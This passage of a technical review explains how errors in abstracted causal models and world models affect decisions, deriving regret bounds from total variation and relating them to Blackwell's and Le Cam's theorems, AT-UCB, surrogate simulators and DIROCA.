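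With unlimited unbiased data, a model that estimates effects would eventually also make perfect decisions, but Fernández-Loría and Provost say this can take a very long time. They cite earlier work on choosing Spotify playlists, in which models trained directly to make good choices kept their advantage over models that estimate effects, even with more than half a billion observations.

In one example, a model made good decisions without estimating effects at all. Criteo, an advertising company, had shown adverts to a randomly chosen 85 percent of about 14 million users. One model estimated how much an advert raised each user's probability of "converting", the action the advertiser wanted. The other predicted only how likely a user was to convert without seeing an advert, and was trained only on users who hadn't seen one. When the researchers used each model to choose whom to target, the second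 produced at least as many extra conversions for any given cost. Such a model can work if the people most likely to convert anyway are also the ones an advert influences most. Otherwise, it would waste adverts on people who were likely to convert without them.

How often errors lead to wrong decisions also depends on how many cases are near the decision threshold. If most customers' true effects are close to it, small errors will reverse many decisions, though each reversal does little harm. But even poor estimates will be good enough if most effects are far from it. Abstraction error does not measure how close the alternatives are, which is why model B in the three-treatment example could have ten times the error of model A and still lead to the best treatment.

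### The same prediction error on two tasks

Two experiments from 2026 show how the location of a prediction error affects the choice of action. They study *world models*, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. These models are not causal abstractions in the strict sense, because the experiments do not use a state map and an intervention map to test them against a more detailed causal model.

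*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) uses a simple computer game on an 8-by-8 grid. An agent has to pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the game's state. Six matter for winning: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions, including a colour that stays the same throughout a game and a switch that flips at every step.

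The researchers built 48 models by taking the true rules of the game and adding different amounts of noise to the relevant and irrelevant numbers. A planner used each model to predict the results of possible sequences of moves, made the first move of the best sequence, and then planned again. Two of the models had almost the same total error (.151 and .152), but the planner won 97 percent of games with the first and 37 percent with the second. The first model had noise only in the irrelevant numbers, while the second had noise in the relevant ones.

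Noise in the distractions never affected the results, even when it raised the total error from .020 to 1.864. Noise in the relevant numbers had little effect until it was large enough to put the agent or key in the wrong cell. The planner won 97 percent of games when this noise had a standard deviation of .1 cells, 85 percent at .2 cells, and 37 percent at .35 cells.

Wang and colleagues then added a second task in which the colour mattered, because it determined which of two possible goals was real and which was a trap. They compared a model with noise in the colour to one with the same amount of noise in the switch.

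| Model | Total error | Games won, colour irrelevant | Games won, colour identifies the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the colour | .310 | 97% | 82% |
| Noise in the switch | .333 | 97% | 97% |

The model with the lower total error did worse on the second task. In 240 games, its planner led the agent into the trap 35 times and ran out of time 8 times. The first task alone gave no reason to prefer either model, and a user who relied on total error would have chosen the worse model for the second task.

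The design made some of these results inevitable, because the planner scored predicted states with a formula that ignored the distractions, so noise in them could not affect its choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on relevant information by definition, and say their contribution is measuring how badly total error can mislead. Their evidence comes from a very small game, and errors in irrelevant information could lead to worse choices if a planner did use that information.

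Among seven models that learned the game from data, neither total error nor error in the six relevant numbers reliably predicted which models performed better. The model with the lowest error in the relevant numbers won only 4 percent of games. In a separate test, a model trained on random moves had small average errors but never won, because it had rarely seen the agent pick up the key and had not learned what happens next. A model can therefore have a low average error and still be wrong about the one situation on which the whole plan depends.

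### Errors shared by every action

A small error can lead to the wrong action if it changes which action ranks highest. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 6. A model that values them at 5.6 and 5.4 is off by only 0.6 on each, but it ranks the worse action first. Overestimating every action by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so a model that values them at 15 and 16 still leads to the right action, even though it is off by 10 on each.

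Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, looked for this pattern in world models that predict an internal, compressed description of what will happen. They tested four kinds of model on four simulated tasks, such as pushing an object into position and moving a jointed arm. For each task they took 256 starting situations and tried 300 action sequences from each one. This let them divide a model's squared error exactly into two parts:

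- The *centre error* is the error in the average outcome of the 300 sequences.
- The *response error* is the error in how each sequence's outcome differs from that average.

They then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the centre error was larger, so correcting only the responses left more total error than correcting only the centre. In six of those 14, correcting the responses still led to better decisions by both of the study's criteria. The corrected predictions ranked the sequences more accurately by their true distance from the goal, and the 30 sequences predicted to be best came closer to it on average. Correcting the centre did not lead to clearly better decisions in any of the 16 combinations. In the ten combinations other than those six, at least one of the comparisons was inconclusive or, in one case, the response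 error was larger.

Centre error can lead to the wrong action because these planners score an outcome by its distance from a goal. Suppose the goal is at 0 on a line and two actions lead to positions 1 and 3, so the first is better. If a model shifts both predictions by −4, to −3 and −1, the second looks better, even though the model has the difference between them exactly right. Whether a shared error changes the decision therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

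Min and colleagues compared two corrections of the same model's predictions, not two separately trained models. Both corrections require knowing the true outcomes in advance, so nobody can use them in practice. In a separate test with a fifth model, which carried out the average of the selected action sequences, correcting the centre worked better on two tasks. Min and colleagues also trained models with several objectives, some designed to improve the responses. Some measures of response error improved, but they did not confirm that these models planned more successfully than models given the same amount of ordinary training.

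On the task of moving a block, better predictions would have helped little. Even when the researchers replaced the predictions with the models' internal descriptions of the real outcomes, the resulting ranking had almost no correlation with how close the block came to its goal. Like the one-state model of smoking, a world model could predict those descriptions perfectly and still not help an agent choose an action.

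## What a small abstraction error guarantees about decisions

Under certain conditions, a small abstraction error limits how much an agent can lose, though it can't guarantee that the agent will choose the best action. The limit applies to every task that meets the conditions, so an analyst can state it before knowing the task.

### The basic bound

The simplest version of the guarantee uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. It assumes that, for every available action, the total variation between the abstracted model's prediction and the reference model's translated prediction is at most e. It also assumes that utility depends only on outcomes the abstracted model keeps, and that the best outcome is worth one unit more than the worst.

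The two models' expected utilities for any action then differ by at most e. Wang (2026) proves this in *Complementary Information Sources* using the probability that utility exceeds a threshold. If utilities run from 0 to 1, expected utility is the average of this probability over all thresholds in that range. Exceeding a particular threshold is a single event, so the two models' probabilities for it differ by at most e, and so do the averages.

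Let b be the best action according to the reference model, and r the action that the abstracted model recommends. The abstracted model undervalues b by at most e, overvalues r by at most e, and ranks r at least as high as b. Therefore

EU\*(b) − EU\*(r) ≤ (EU_M(b) + e) − (EU_M(r) − e) ≤ 2e.

Regret is therefore at most 2e for every task that meets the conditions. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) uses the same argument for an agent with slightly wrong beliefs about the state of the world. If those beliefs are within total variation distance ε of the correct ones, the agent's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best choice.

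In general, no smaller limit on regret is possible. Suppose two actions succeed with probabilities .6 and .4, and a model gives both a probability of .5. The model is off by .1 on each action, and an agent who breaks the tie by choosing the worse action has a regret of .2.

Known costs don't weaken the bound. If a treatment has a cost of .35, both models' expected utilities for it fall by .35, so the difference between them stays the same. Utilities therefore only have to stay within a one-unit range across the outcomes of any single action.

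The table applies the bound to the three-treatment example. Its last column gives the largest regret that any combination of treatment costs can produce when recovery has a utility of 1.

| | Largest error | Guaranteed limit on regret | Largest regret at any costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .03 | .06 | .04 |
| Model B | .30 | .60 | .40 |

Model A undervalues the first treatment by .03 and overvalues the second by .01, so the second can look as good as the first when it is .04 worse. Model B overvalues the first treatment by .30 and undervalues the third by .10, which allows a regret of .40.

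A doctor who knows A's predictions and its maximum error, but not the true recovery rates, can sometimes set a tighter limit on regret than the general one. The limit falls by the recommended action's predicted lead over the next-best action. If the treatments are free, A predicts a lead of .02 for the second treatment, so regret is at most .06 − .02 = .04. If the first treatment costs .35, the second leads by .37, which is more than the errors could account for, so the doctor can be sure that the second treatment is best.

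The bound also holds for models simplified in stages. Total variation is compositional, like the Jensen-Shannon distance, so the regret after two steps with errors e₁ and e₂ is at most 2(e₁ + e₂).

### Converting a Jensen-Shannon distance

Rischel and Weichwald measure error by Jensen-Shannon distance instead of total variation. *Pinsker's inequality*, which *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) uses for a similar purpose, makes it possible to convert one into the other. For two distributions P and Q, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence in bits,

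KL(P, Q) ≥ (2 / ln 2) · TV(P, Q)².

The square of the Jensen-Shannon distance d is the average divergence of P and Q from the midpoint between them. In total variation, each is half as far from the midpoint as from the other. Applying the inequality to both halves gives

d² ≥ (2 / ln 2) · (TV(P, Q) / 2)² = TV(P, Q)² / (2 ln 2).

Total variation is therefore at most √(2 ln 2) · d, or about 1.18d, and regret is at most about 2.35d.

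| Jensen-Shannon distance in bits | Total variation at most | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|
| .05 | .06 | .12 |
| .10 | .12 | .24 |
| .20 | .24 | .47 |
| .37 | .44 | .87 |

A distance of .37 guarantees only that an agent loses no more than 87 percent of the utility range. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (Sason, 2014) gives the exact relationship between the distance and the largest possible total variation. At a distance of .37, this lowers the largest possible total variation only from .44 to .43, and the limit on regret from 87 to 86 percent of the utility range. Even then, a distance above about .43 guarantees nothing, because the limit on regret exceeds the whole utility range.

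Rischel and Weichwald published an error of .37 for the twice-simplified air-conditioner model. This is about .45 in bits, so it guarantees nothing about decisions. Calculating the total variation directly gives about .38, which sets a limit of about .75.

How much the conversion loosens the limit on regret depends on the outcomes. For the total-cholesterol model with diets that all raise LDL, the Jensen-Shannon distance of .18 gives a limit of .42, close to the .38 that follows from the total variation of .19. But if a side effect never occurs in the reference model and has a probability of .01 in the abstracted one, the total variation of .01 gives a limit of .02, while the Jensen-Shannon distance of about .07 gives a limit of .17. Anyone who has both models and wants a guarantee about decisions should therefore calculate total variation directly.

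### When the guarantee does not apply

The bound fails if utility depends on detail that the abstracted model discards, such as Disease 1 in the cholesterol example. The model with only one possible state is therefore guaranteed zero regret only on tasks where every outcome is equally good.

Losing a little relevant detail does limited harm. Suppose the utilities of the detailed outcomes within any coarse outcome differ by at most v, and the agent values each coarse outcome at the midpoint of its utilities' range. This adds at most v/2 to the error in each action's expected utility, so regret is at most 2e + v. In the earlier example that merged rewards of 1 and 1.1, v is .1 and e is zero, so regret can be at most .1. The actual regret is .015.

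The guarantee also depends on the scale of the payoffs. If utility ranges over R units instead of one, the limit becomes 2eR. *Le Cam Distortion* (2025) proves a similar result for replacing one source of data with another. If one source can imitate the other with error at most ε and losses range from 0 to B, the replacement raises the worst-case expected loss by at most Bε.

Rare disasters can make R very large. Suppose recovery has a utility of 1, failure to recover 0 and death −100. If an abstracted model omits a 1-in-1,000 risk of death and counts those patients as not recovering, the total variation distance is only .001. But R is 101, so the limit on regret is about .20. The omission alone overstates the treatment's expected utility by .1, as much as overstating the recovery rate by 10 percentage points would.

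People may also carry out a coarse action in ways that the intervention map does not represent. Suppose the map assumes that 8 in 11 diets raise LDL and the rest raise HDL, so that the fitted model's risk of .61 at medium total cholesterol is exactly right. Enjoying these diets adds .3 to a patient's utility, and heart disease has a utility of −1. Under the model, medium cholesterol has a value of .3 − .61 = −.31 and low cholesterol has a value of −.40, so the model recommends medium. But if the patient's clinic offers only diets that raise LDL, the true value of medium cholesterol is .3 − .8 = −.50. The patient then has a regret of .10, although the guarantee was of zero regret.

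If the mixture of methods in use differs from the intervention map by a total variation of at most m, the limit becomes 2(e + m). This follows because, as Wang shows, passing two distributions through the same random process never increases the total variation between them. For the clinic, m is 3/11, so the limit is about .55.

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) defines an exact abstraction for a fixed set of interventions on each model and a fixed distribution of background factors. An error calculated for one hospital's patients therefore guarantees nothing about another hospital whose patients differ in ways that affect the outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a standard kind of abstraction can turn a model that correctly predicts the effects of real actions into one that does not.

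Finally, the bound covers a single decision. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) considers an agent that acts repeatedly, earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step. If a model's predictions for one step are off by at most β, its estimate of the total reward from a fixed strategy can be off by β/(1 − γ)². With γ = .9 and β = .01, an error of 1 percent in each step's predictions can become an error of 1 in a total that is at most 10, or 10 percent. Regret can be twice as large. The 2e bound still holds if an analyst treats a whole plan as one action and measures the error in its final outcomes.

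### Blackwell's theorem

Statisticians have long studied what makes one source of information better than another for every task. A *source* produces a signal whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world, and someone chooses an action after seeing the signal. For example, a medical test is a source, and the unknown state is whether the patient is ill.

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as useful as a second in every decision problem exactly when the second is a *garbling* of the first. This means someone could reproduce the second source's signals by adding random noise to the first's, without knowing the true state.

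Suppose a "balanced" test gives the right result for 90 percent of ill patients and 90 percent of healthy ones. Reversing its result at random one time in five produces a second test that is right for 74 percent of each group. By Blackwell's theorem, the balanced test is at least as useful as the second one to every doctor, whatever treatments are available and however harmful each kind of mistake is.

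van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, gives short proofs of both directions of the theorem. One direction is easy: a doctor with the balanced test can add the noise and then do whatever they would have done with the noisier test. The other direction is harder. It says that if no amount or kind of noise can turn one source into another, there must be some decision problem in which the other source is more useful.

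Many pairs of sources have no such ranking. Consider a "cautious" test that detects every illness but also gives a positive result for 40 percent of healthy people. Neither this test nor the balanced one is a garbling of the other. If half the patients are ill and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the balanced test is better because it leads to mistakes in 10 percent of cases instead of 20. But the cautious test is better if missing an illness is 100 times as bad as treating a healthy person.

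### Le Cam's deficiency

Lucien Le Cam extended this theory in 1964 to sources that can imitate each other only approximately. To find the *deficiency* of source p relative to source q, one chooses the noise that makes p imitate q as closely as possible, and then takes the total variation in the state where the imitation is worst:

δ(p, q) = min over noise K of max over states ω of TV( K(p_ω), q_ω ).

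The best way to imitate the cautious test with the balanced one is to keep every positive result and change 40 percent of the negative results to positive. Ill patients then test positive 94 percent of the time instead of 100 percent, and healthy patients 46 percent instead of 40 percent, so the deficiency is .06. The best way to imitate the balanced test with the cautious one is to keep about 71 percent of the positive results and change the rest to negative, which leaves a deficiency of about .19.

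By Le Cam's theorem, the deficiency of p relative to q is the most expected utility that anyone can lose by having p instead of q in any decision problem with utilities between 0 and 1. A doctor with such utilities loses at most .06 in expected utility by having the balanced test instead of the cautious one, and can lose up to .19 by having the cautious test instead of the balanced one.

The restriction on utilities is necessary because, as Wang points out, multiplying all the payoffs could otherwise make any loss arbitrarily large. Van Rooyen proves a version of the theorem for people who already have fixed probabilities for the states, and shows that deficiencies satisfy the triangle inequality. The total loss from successive replacements is therefore at most the sum of the losses from each one.

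Deficiency can also justify working with a simpler problem. *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) explains that if two sequences of experiments become equivalent as the amount of data grows, statisticians can study the simpler one and transfer what they learn to the more complicated one.

### From sources of information to causal models

Blackwell's and Le Cam's theorems concern signals that people see before they act, while a causal model predicts the result of each possible action. Published work only partly connects the two. *Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability* (2020) proves a version of Blackwell's theorem in category theory, the branch of mathematics that Rischel and Weichwald also use, but it concerns sources of information. Rischel and Weichwald do not derive their claim that resemblance to a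 reference model helps select widely useful models.

The inequality between total variation and expected utility is an established result, and so is the 2ε bound for agents with inaccurate beliefs. Applying them to the error of an abstracted causal model is an inference made here, not a theorem from these works. The extensions to discarded detail and unforeseen methods are also inferences made here, as are the two arguments that follow.

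The first argument shows that a large error always matters for some task. Suppose the abstracted model overstates the probability of some event under some action by e, for example by giving .7 instead of .5. The action has a utility of 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and the alternative has a guaranteed utility of .69. Choosing by the model means taking the action, whose true expected utility is .5, so regret is .19. Raising the guaranteed utility towards .7 brings regret arbitrarily close to e, which is .2 here. If the model understates the probability instead, the same argument applies to the event not happening.

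If the tasks include ones with a suitable safe alternative, the largest regret over all tasks with a one-unit range of utility is therefore between e and 2e. Abstraction error, measured by total variation, plays a similar role to Le Cam's deficiency, in that it equals the worst loss from any such task up to a factor of two. In the example with three treatments, both models fall within this range. The largest regret is .04 for model A, whose error is .03, and .40 for model B, whose error is .30.

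The second argument applies deficiency directly to causal models. The intervention is the unknown state, the outcome is the signal, and the state map takes the place of the noise. An abstraction error of e means the reference model can imitate the abstracted one to within e, but it doesn't limit how badly the abstracted model imitates the reference model.

The one-state model of smoking shows the difference. An analyst can reproduce it exactly from the reference model by ignoring whether a person gets lung cancer. In the other direction, the analyst can only assign everyone the same risk, although the reference model's risks are .10 for non-smokers and .34 for smokers. The best single value is .22, which is off by .12 for both groups. An analyst who wants to know how much information an abstraction has lost can therefore calculate the deficiency in both directions.

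### Using a cheap model to discard actions

*Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* uses a bound of this kind in an algorithm called AT-UCB. The agent has a detailed model that takes a lot of compute to run and a coarse model that takes little. It tries to find the best action in the detailed model while losing as little reward as possible.

The algorithm relies on Zennaro and colleagues' result that an action's expected reward differs between the two models by at most s + e, where s is the reward discrepancy and e is now the abstraction error in Wasserstein distance. A detailed action that corresponds to the best coarse action is therefore at most 2(s + e) worse than the best detailed action. This bound has the same form as the 2e bound, but it doesn't include the range of utility because s and e are already in units of reward.

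The result also works in the other direction. The coarse counterpart of the best detailed action can be at most 2(s + e) worse than the best coarse action. The algorithm uses this to decide which actions to discard:

1. Run the cheap model n′ times, dividing the runs equally among the coarse actions, and calculate each action's average reward.
2. Discard every coarse action whose average is more than a chosen threshold below the highest one.
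3. Take all the detailed actions that correspond to the remaining coarse ones, and run a standard bandit algorithm on them for n rounds in the detailed model.

The standard algorithm is UCB ("upper confidence bound"). In each round, it adds an allowance for uncertainty to each action's estimated reward and picks the action with the highest total, so it keeps testing actions that might still be best.

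Suppose s + e is .05 and the coarse actions have expected rewards of .70, .65, .40 and .30. The right threshold is 2 × .05 = .10, so the algorithm discards the last two actions, whose expected rewards are more than .10 below the highest. Without sampling error, this never removes the best detailed action.

With the threshold set at 2(s + e) and enough runs of the cheap model, the expected total regret over n rounds is at most

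n′C + Σ ( 3Δ_a + 16 ln(n) / Δ_a ) + 2Δ_max.

Here C is the cost of one run of the coarse model, Δ_a is how much worse action a is than the best action, and Δ_max is the largest of these differences. The sum covers the inferior detailed actions whose coarse counterparts are within the threshold. The last term allows for the chance, at most 2/n, that the coarse runs lead the algorithm to keep or discard the wrong actions. The usual bound for UCB contains the same sum over all the inferior actions, so AT-UCB has a better guarantee when C is small and the coarse model rules out many inferior actions.

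The bound holds when the random variation in rewards is on a scale of about 1. It is not very informative for short runs. If an action is 0.5 worse than the best one and n is 100, its term in the sum is about 149, although choosing it in all 100 rounds would reduce the total expected reward by only 50.

The paper tests AT-UCB on a simulated epidemic. The detailed model has ten communities of 100 people, who become infected, recover and later lose their immunity at rates that depend on the community. The agent chooses one community to lock down for a fixed period, and the reward is the negative of the total number of infections, summed over all time steps. The coarse model has four communities of 50 people and uses time steps four times as long.

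The experiment compared AT-UCB with ordinary UCB at different thresholds. Each of its ten repetitions used 20 runs of the coarse model, five for each coarse community, followed by 100 rounds in the detailed model. AT-UCB had lower regret when the threshold was small enough. Its advantage shrank as the threshold rose, because more of the inferior communities remained.

The conditions favoured the algorithm because the best detailed community belonged to the best coarse one, and rewards in the coarse model varied little compared with the differences between actions. Even a very low threshold therefore rarely removed the best community. With a less faithful coarse model, a low threshold could discard the best action before the algorithm tried it in the detailed model.

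The simulation also doesn't test the threshold that the theory recommends, because the researchers varied the threshold freely and reported no values for s or e. The recommended threshold would probably have been too large for the algorithm to discard anything. The detailed model has five times as many people and almost four times as many time steps, so its totals are nearly 20 times as large if similar proportions of people are infected. Since s + e is at least the difference between the two models' expected rewards, the threshold would then be far larger than any difference between the coarse actions. Putting the rewards on a common scale first could avoid this.

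In general, the guarantee requires the agent to know s + e in advance. The paper suggests that an expert may be able to supply a trustworthy upper limit, but acknowledges that this is unrealistic when the models are hard to interpret. Both s and e are maximums over all actions, so estimating them means running the expensive model on every action, including those the algorithm would otherwise discard without trying.

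## Error measures fitted to a known range of uses

People often know roughly what they will use a model for without knowing the exact task. For example, a hospital may know which treatments it can offer but not what they will cost. It can ignore errors about treatments it cannot offer. If the first of the three treatments is unavailable, model A's largest error falls from .03 to .01 and model B's from .30 to .10. The 2e limit on regret therefore falls from .06 to .02 for A and from .60 to .20 for B.

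Researchers have proposed several ways to use such partial knowledge when choosing an abstracted model. These methods differ in what the modeller must know in advance and in what can go wrong if the model's use later changes.

### Four comparisons between two models

An abstraction error compares two routes from an intervention to an outcome. The intervention can be detailed or coarse, and so can the outcome, so there are four possible comparisons. Zennaro and colleagues, who devised the example of the two smoking laboratories, define an error measure for each.

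| Measure | From → to | Route through the detailed model | Route through the coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | detailed intervention → coarse outcome | run the model, translate the outcome | translate the intervention, run the model |
| Information loss | detailed intervention → detailed outcome | run the model | translate the intervention, run the model, translate the outcome back |
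| Superresolution information loss | coarse intervention → coarse outcome | translate the intervention into detail, run the model, translate the outcome | run the model |
| Superresolution consistency | coarse intervention → detailed outcome | translate the intervention into detail, run the model | run the model, translate the outcome back |

Each measure suits a different use:

- Consistency matters when two laboratories feed the same coarse health index into one procedure for deciding who needs further examination. If the error is small, both refer about the same proportion of patients.
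- Information loss matters when a laboratory replaces an expensive part of its detailed model with a coarse model and uses the results in the rest of its calculations.
- Superresolution information loss matters when a laboratory has built other calculations on its coarse model and now wants to run the same experiments in a more detailed one.
- Superresolution consistency matters when a decision procedure designed around detailed outcomes reconstructed from the coarse model will receive outcomes from the detailed model instead.

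One coarse state can stand for several detailed ones, so translating from coarse to detailed requires choosing how to divide the probability among them. These measures divide it equally. Medium total cholesterol would mean high LDL half the time and high HDL the other half, whatever diets people follow. Zennaro and colleagues acknowledge that an equal division may be physically meaningless, and point to Rischel and Weichwald's intervention map as a way to specify the real proportions.

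Information loss is never smaller than any of the other three errors, because translating two results in the same way can't increase the Jensen-Shannon distance between them. A modeller who is unsure which measure applies can therefore use information loss as an upper limit on the other three. But Zennaro (2025) points out in *Causal Abstraction* that an abstraction with the lowest error on one measure may not have the lowest on another.

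Information loss doesn't always rule out useless models either. The one-state model of smoking has a consistency error of zero but an information loss of about .32, because translating its only outcome back gives everyone a 50 percent risk of lung cancer. Lab B's model scores .385 on all four measures, so the one-state model still appears better, even though only Lab B's model represents smoking as harmful.

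### Choosing which interventions to check

The modeller also has to decide which pairs of causes and effects to include. Zennaro and colleagues call these pairs the *assessment set* and take the largest error over them. They describe four options for choosing the set.

The *complete* set pairs every group of coarse variables with every other non-overlapping group. It includes pairs that go from an effect to its cause, such as from health to smoking. Setting someone's health doesn't change whether they smoke, so this pair only compares how common smoking is in the two models.

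The *causal* set keeps only pairs in which the intervention can affect the outcome. The error can still depend on how common other causes are. If environment and genes both cause lung cancer, for example, the average effect of changing the environment depends on how many people have each genetic type.

The *parental* set pairs each variable with its direct causes, so the error depends only on the mechanisms. In a *custom* set, the user lists the pairs of interest. Both can leave far fewer pairs to evaluate than the complete set. A coarse model with ten variables has 57,002 pairs in its complete set but at most ten in its parental set.

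However, checking only the parental set can miss errors in longer chains. In an invented example, half of all people smoke, smoking always produces tar, and non-smokers have none. Smoking raises the risk of cancer from .1 to .3 by a route that doesn't involve tar, and tar itself is harmless. A coarse model contains the chain from smoking to tar to cancer, with a cancer risk of .2 whether or not tar is present. It correctly predicts the effects of smoking on tar and of setting tar on cancer, so its parental error is zero. But it wrongly implies that smoking doesn't affect cancer. Checking the causal set would reveal this mistake, because that set includes the effect of smoking on cancer.

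### Two experiments with a model of lung cancer

Zennaro and colleagues tested these choices on a standard toy model with twelve variables, including smoking, coughing, fatigue and car accidents. In the first experiment, the coarse model had only smoking and a two-valued health index that summarised coughing and fatigue. An algorithm tried every state map with three candidate mechanisms, then selected one abstraction for low consistency error and another for low information loss.

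With the abstraction chosen for consistency, the detailed and coarse models gave nearly the same results for the health index. Among non-smokers, the probability of an index of 1 was .607 in the detailed model and .600 in the coarse one. With the abstraction chosen for information loss, these probabilities were .413 and .498.

The abstraction chosen for consistency achieved its close match through an odd definition of health. It gives an index of 1 to people with both symptoms or neither, and 0 to people with exactly one. The two laboratories would refer similar proportions of patients for examination, but the index would be a poor guide to which patients need examining. The abstraction chosen for information loss gives an index of 1 only to people with both symptoms.

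The researchers also used each abstraction to replace part of the detailed model, and then predicted car accidents.

| Source of the prediction | Accident risk without smoking | Accident risk with smoking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | .679 | .766 | .087 |
| Abstraction chosen for consistency | .256 | .341 | .085 |
| Abstraction chosen for information loss | .427 | .680 | .253 |

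Minimising information loss gave better predictions of both risks, as intended. But the abstraction chosen for consistency gave a much better estimate of the difference that smoking makes, which is what matters for deciding whether to smoke. If someone cares only about accidents, with a utility of −1, and the pleasure of smoking, with a utility of .15, then smoking is better by .15 − .087 = .063 according to the detailed model. The abstraction chosen for consistency leads to the same choice, while the other leads the person not to smoke, with a regret of .063. So a measure chosen to suit a kind of prediction may not suit decisions based on that prediction.

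The second experiment compared assessment sets. The coarse model had three variables: environment, genes and lung cancer. The researchers wanted the detailed model to reproduce the coarse model's predictions about changes in the environment, so they minimised superresolution information loss.

| Source of the lung cancer probability | Environment 0 | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
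| Coarse model (the target) | .445 | .555 | .655 |
| Detailed model, abstraction chosen with the causal set | .194 | .271 | .438 |
| Detailed model, abstraction chosen with the parental set | .563 | .730 | .807 |
| Detailed model, abstraction chosen with a custom set | .557 | .730 | .806 |

The custom set contained only the effect of environment on lung cancer. It led to the same abstraction as the parental set, and the small differences between their rows are sampling error. The causal set led to worse predictions for all three environments. Its abstraction also translated lung cancer in the detailed model as no lung cancer in the coarse one, so the .194 is the detailed model's probability of *not* having the disease.

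Minimizing error over a custom set with one pair always selects the candidate with the lowest error for that pair, so the experiment mainly shows how much accuracy can be lost by using a broader set. The published errors also show that the narrower set loses accuracy elsewhere. The custom abstraction has an error of .129 for changes in the environment and .221 for joint changes in environment and genes. Every candidate's largest error over the causal set is at least .254, so this abstraction's error for changes in genes alone must be at least .254.

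### Training a fast model on the policies of interest

An *agent-based simulator* represents every individual in a population, which can make it too slow for comparing many policies. Researchers often train a faster model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) treats the surrogate as an abstraction of the simulator and fits it to the simulator's behaviour under the policies decision-makers want to compare.

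The user has to know in advance which totals matter, such as the number of infected people, and how much weight to give each policy. The method samples policies in proportion to these weights and runs the simulator on them. It then adjusts the surrogate and the intervention map to reduce the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the simulator's outcomes and the surrogate's.

Dyer and colleagues tested this on a simulated epidemic in which people on a grid infect their neighbours, recover and later lose their immunity. A lockdown stops all transmission for a few time steps. They trained each of three kinds of surrogate twice, once on runs with and without lockdowns and once only on runs without them. The table compares the surrogates' average squared errors.

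| Surrogate | Tests that included lockdowns: error after training without lockdowns, relative to training with them | Tests without lockdowns: error after training with lockdowns, relative to training without them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard epidemic equations | 2.7 times | 4.2 times |
| Neural network | 14 times | 1.4 times |
| Equations combined with a neural network | 5.5 times | 1.4 times |

In one example, a lockdown reduced infections in the simulator. The combined surrogate predicted this reduction if its training had included lockdowns. Otherwise, it predicted that the lockdown would temporarily increase infections, which could lead a government to reject an effective policy.

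The last column shows how much accuracy is lost by covering a wider range. Dyer and colleagues call this loss minor, which is reasonable for the two surrogates with neural networks. But the error of the epidemic equations more than quadrupled, so a simple surrogate may be unable to fit a wide range of policies well.

Dyer and colleagues warn that a low average error can also hide a large error for one policy. This is especially dangerous when the surrogate is used to find the best policy. Suppose a surrogate correctly predicts that 19 policies each have a .5 chance of success, but predicts .9 for a twentieth policy whose true chance is .4. The average error is only .025, but anyone who follows the surrogate will choose the twentieth policy and have a regret of .1.

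Dyer and colleagues prove a limit on how common such errors can be. The probability of drawing a policy whose divergence is at least ε is no more than the average *cross-entropy* divided by ε. Cross-entropy is the divergence plus a term for the simulator's own randomness, so it is usually well above zero even for a perfect surrogate. In the tests that included lockdowns, the best surrogate had an average cross-entropy of about 1,987. For any ε below that, the limit exceeds 100 percent, so it is uninformative about ordinary errors. The surrogate's accuracy in the tests is better evidence for it, but only for policies like those tested.

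### Allowing for different populations

The policies may stay the same while the population changes, for example from one hospital to another. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* presents a method, DIROCA, for choosing a state map that works for a range of populations.

The user sets a radius, in Wasserstein distance, around the estimated distribution of background factors. DIROCA then looks for the state map with the lowest worst-case error across the distributions within that radius. A radius of zero gives an ordinary abstraction for one population, while an unlimited radius would require the abstraction to work for every population. The user also needs to know both causal structures, the relevant interventions and the intervention map.

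The paper shows how to choose a radius large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. This protects against errors from limited data, but the user still has to judge how different future populations might be. The required radius shrinks slowly as data accumulate. For a detailed model with six variables, halving the radius takes about 64 times as many samples.

Within the radius, the worst-case error is at most the average over interventions of

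(z + r_h + k · r_ℓ)².

Here z is the error on the original data for that intervention, r_h and r_ℓ are the largest allowed shifts in the coarse and detailed models, and k is the largest factor by which the state map stretches differences. The guarantee holds for the worst population within the radius, but it averages over interventions, so one treatment could still have a large error. It does not cover populations outside the radius.

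On simulated linear models, DIROCA was slightly less accurate on clean data than a version that ignored possible shifts, but more accurate once the researchers added enough random noise. In a nonlinear simulation, DIROCA was more accurate even without noise. On images of coloured digits, with every test sample corrupted, its average error was 215, compared with 22,201 for the version that ignored shifts and 471 for the best of the other methods. A smaller radius reduced DIROCA's error to 48, but the researchers identified that radius by its performance, which a user facing an unknown shift could not do. On battery manufacturing data, the errors were 297 for DIROCA and 320 for the version that ignored shifts, a small difference compared with their standard deviations of 168 and 148.

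### Agreeing only on values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. It often uses a model of its environment to estimate the *value* of each state, meaning the total future reward it can expect from there. The agent starts with provisional values v and repeatedly improves them with a calculation called a *Bellman update*:

new v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) · v(s′) ].

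The new value of state s is the expected immediate reward r plus the average value of the next state s′, discounted by γ. Here π is the agent's policy, and p gives the probability of each next state.

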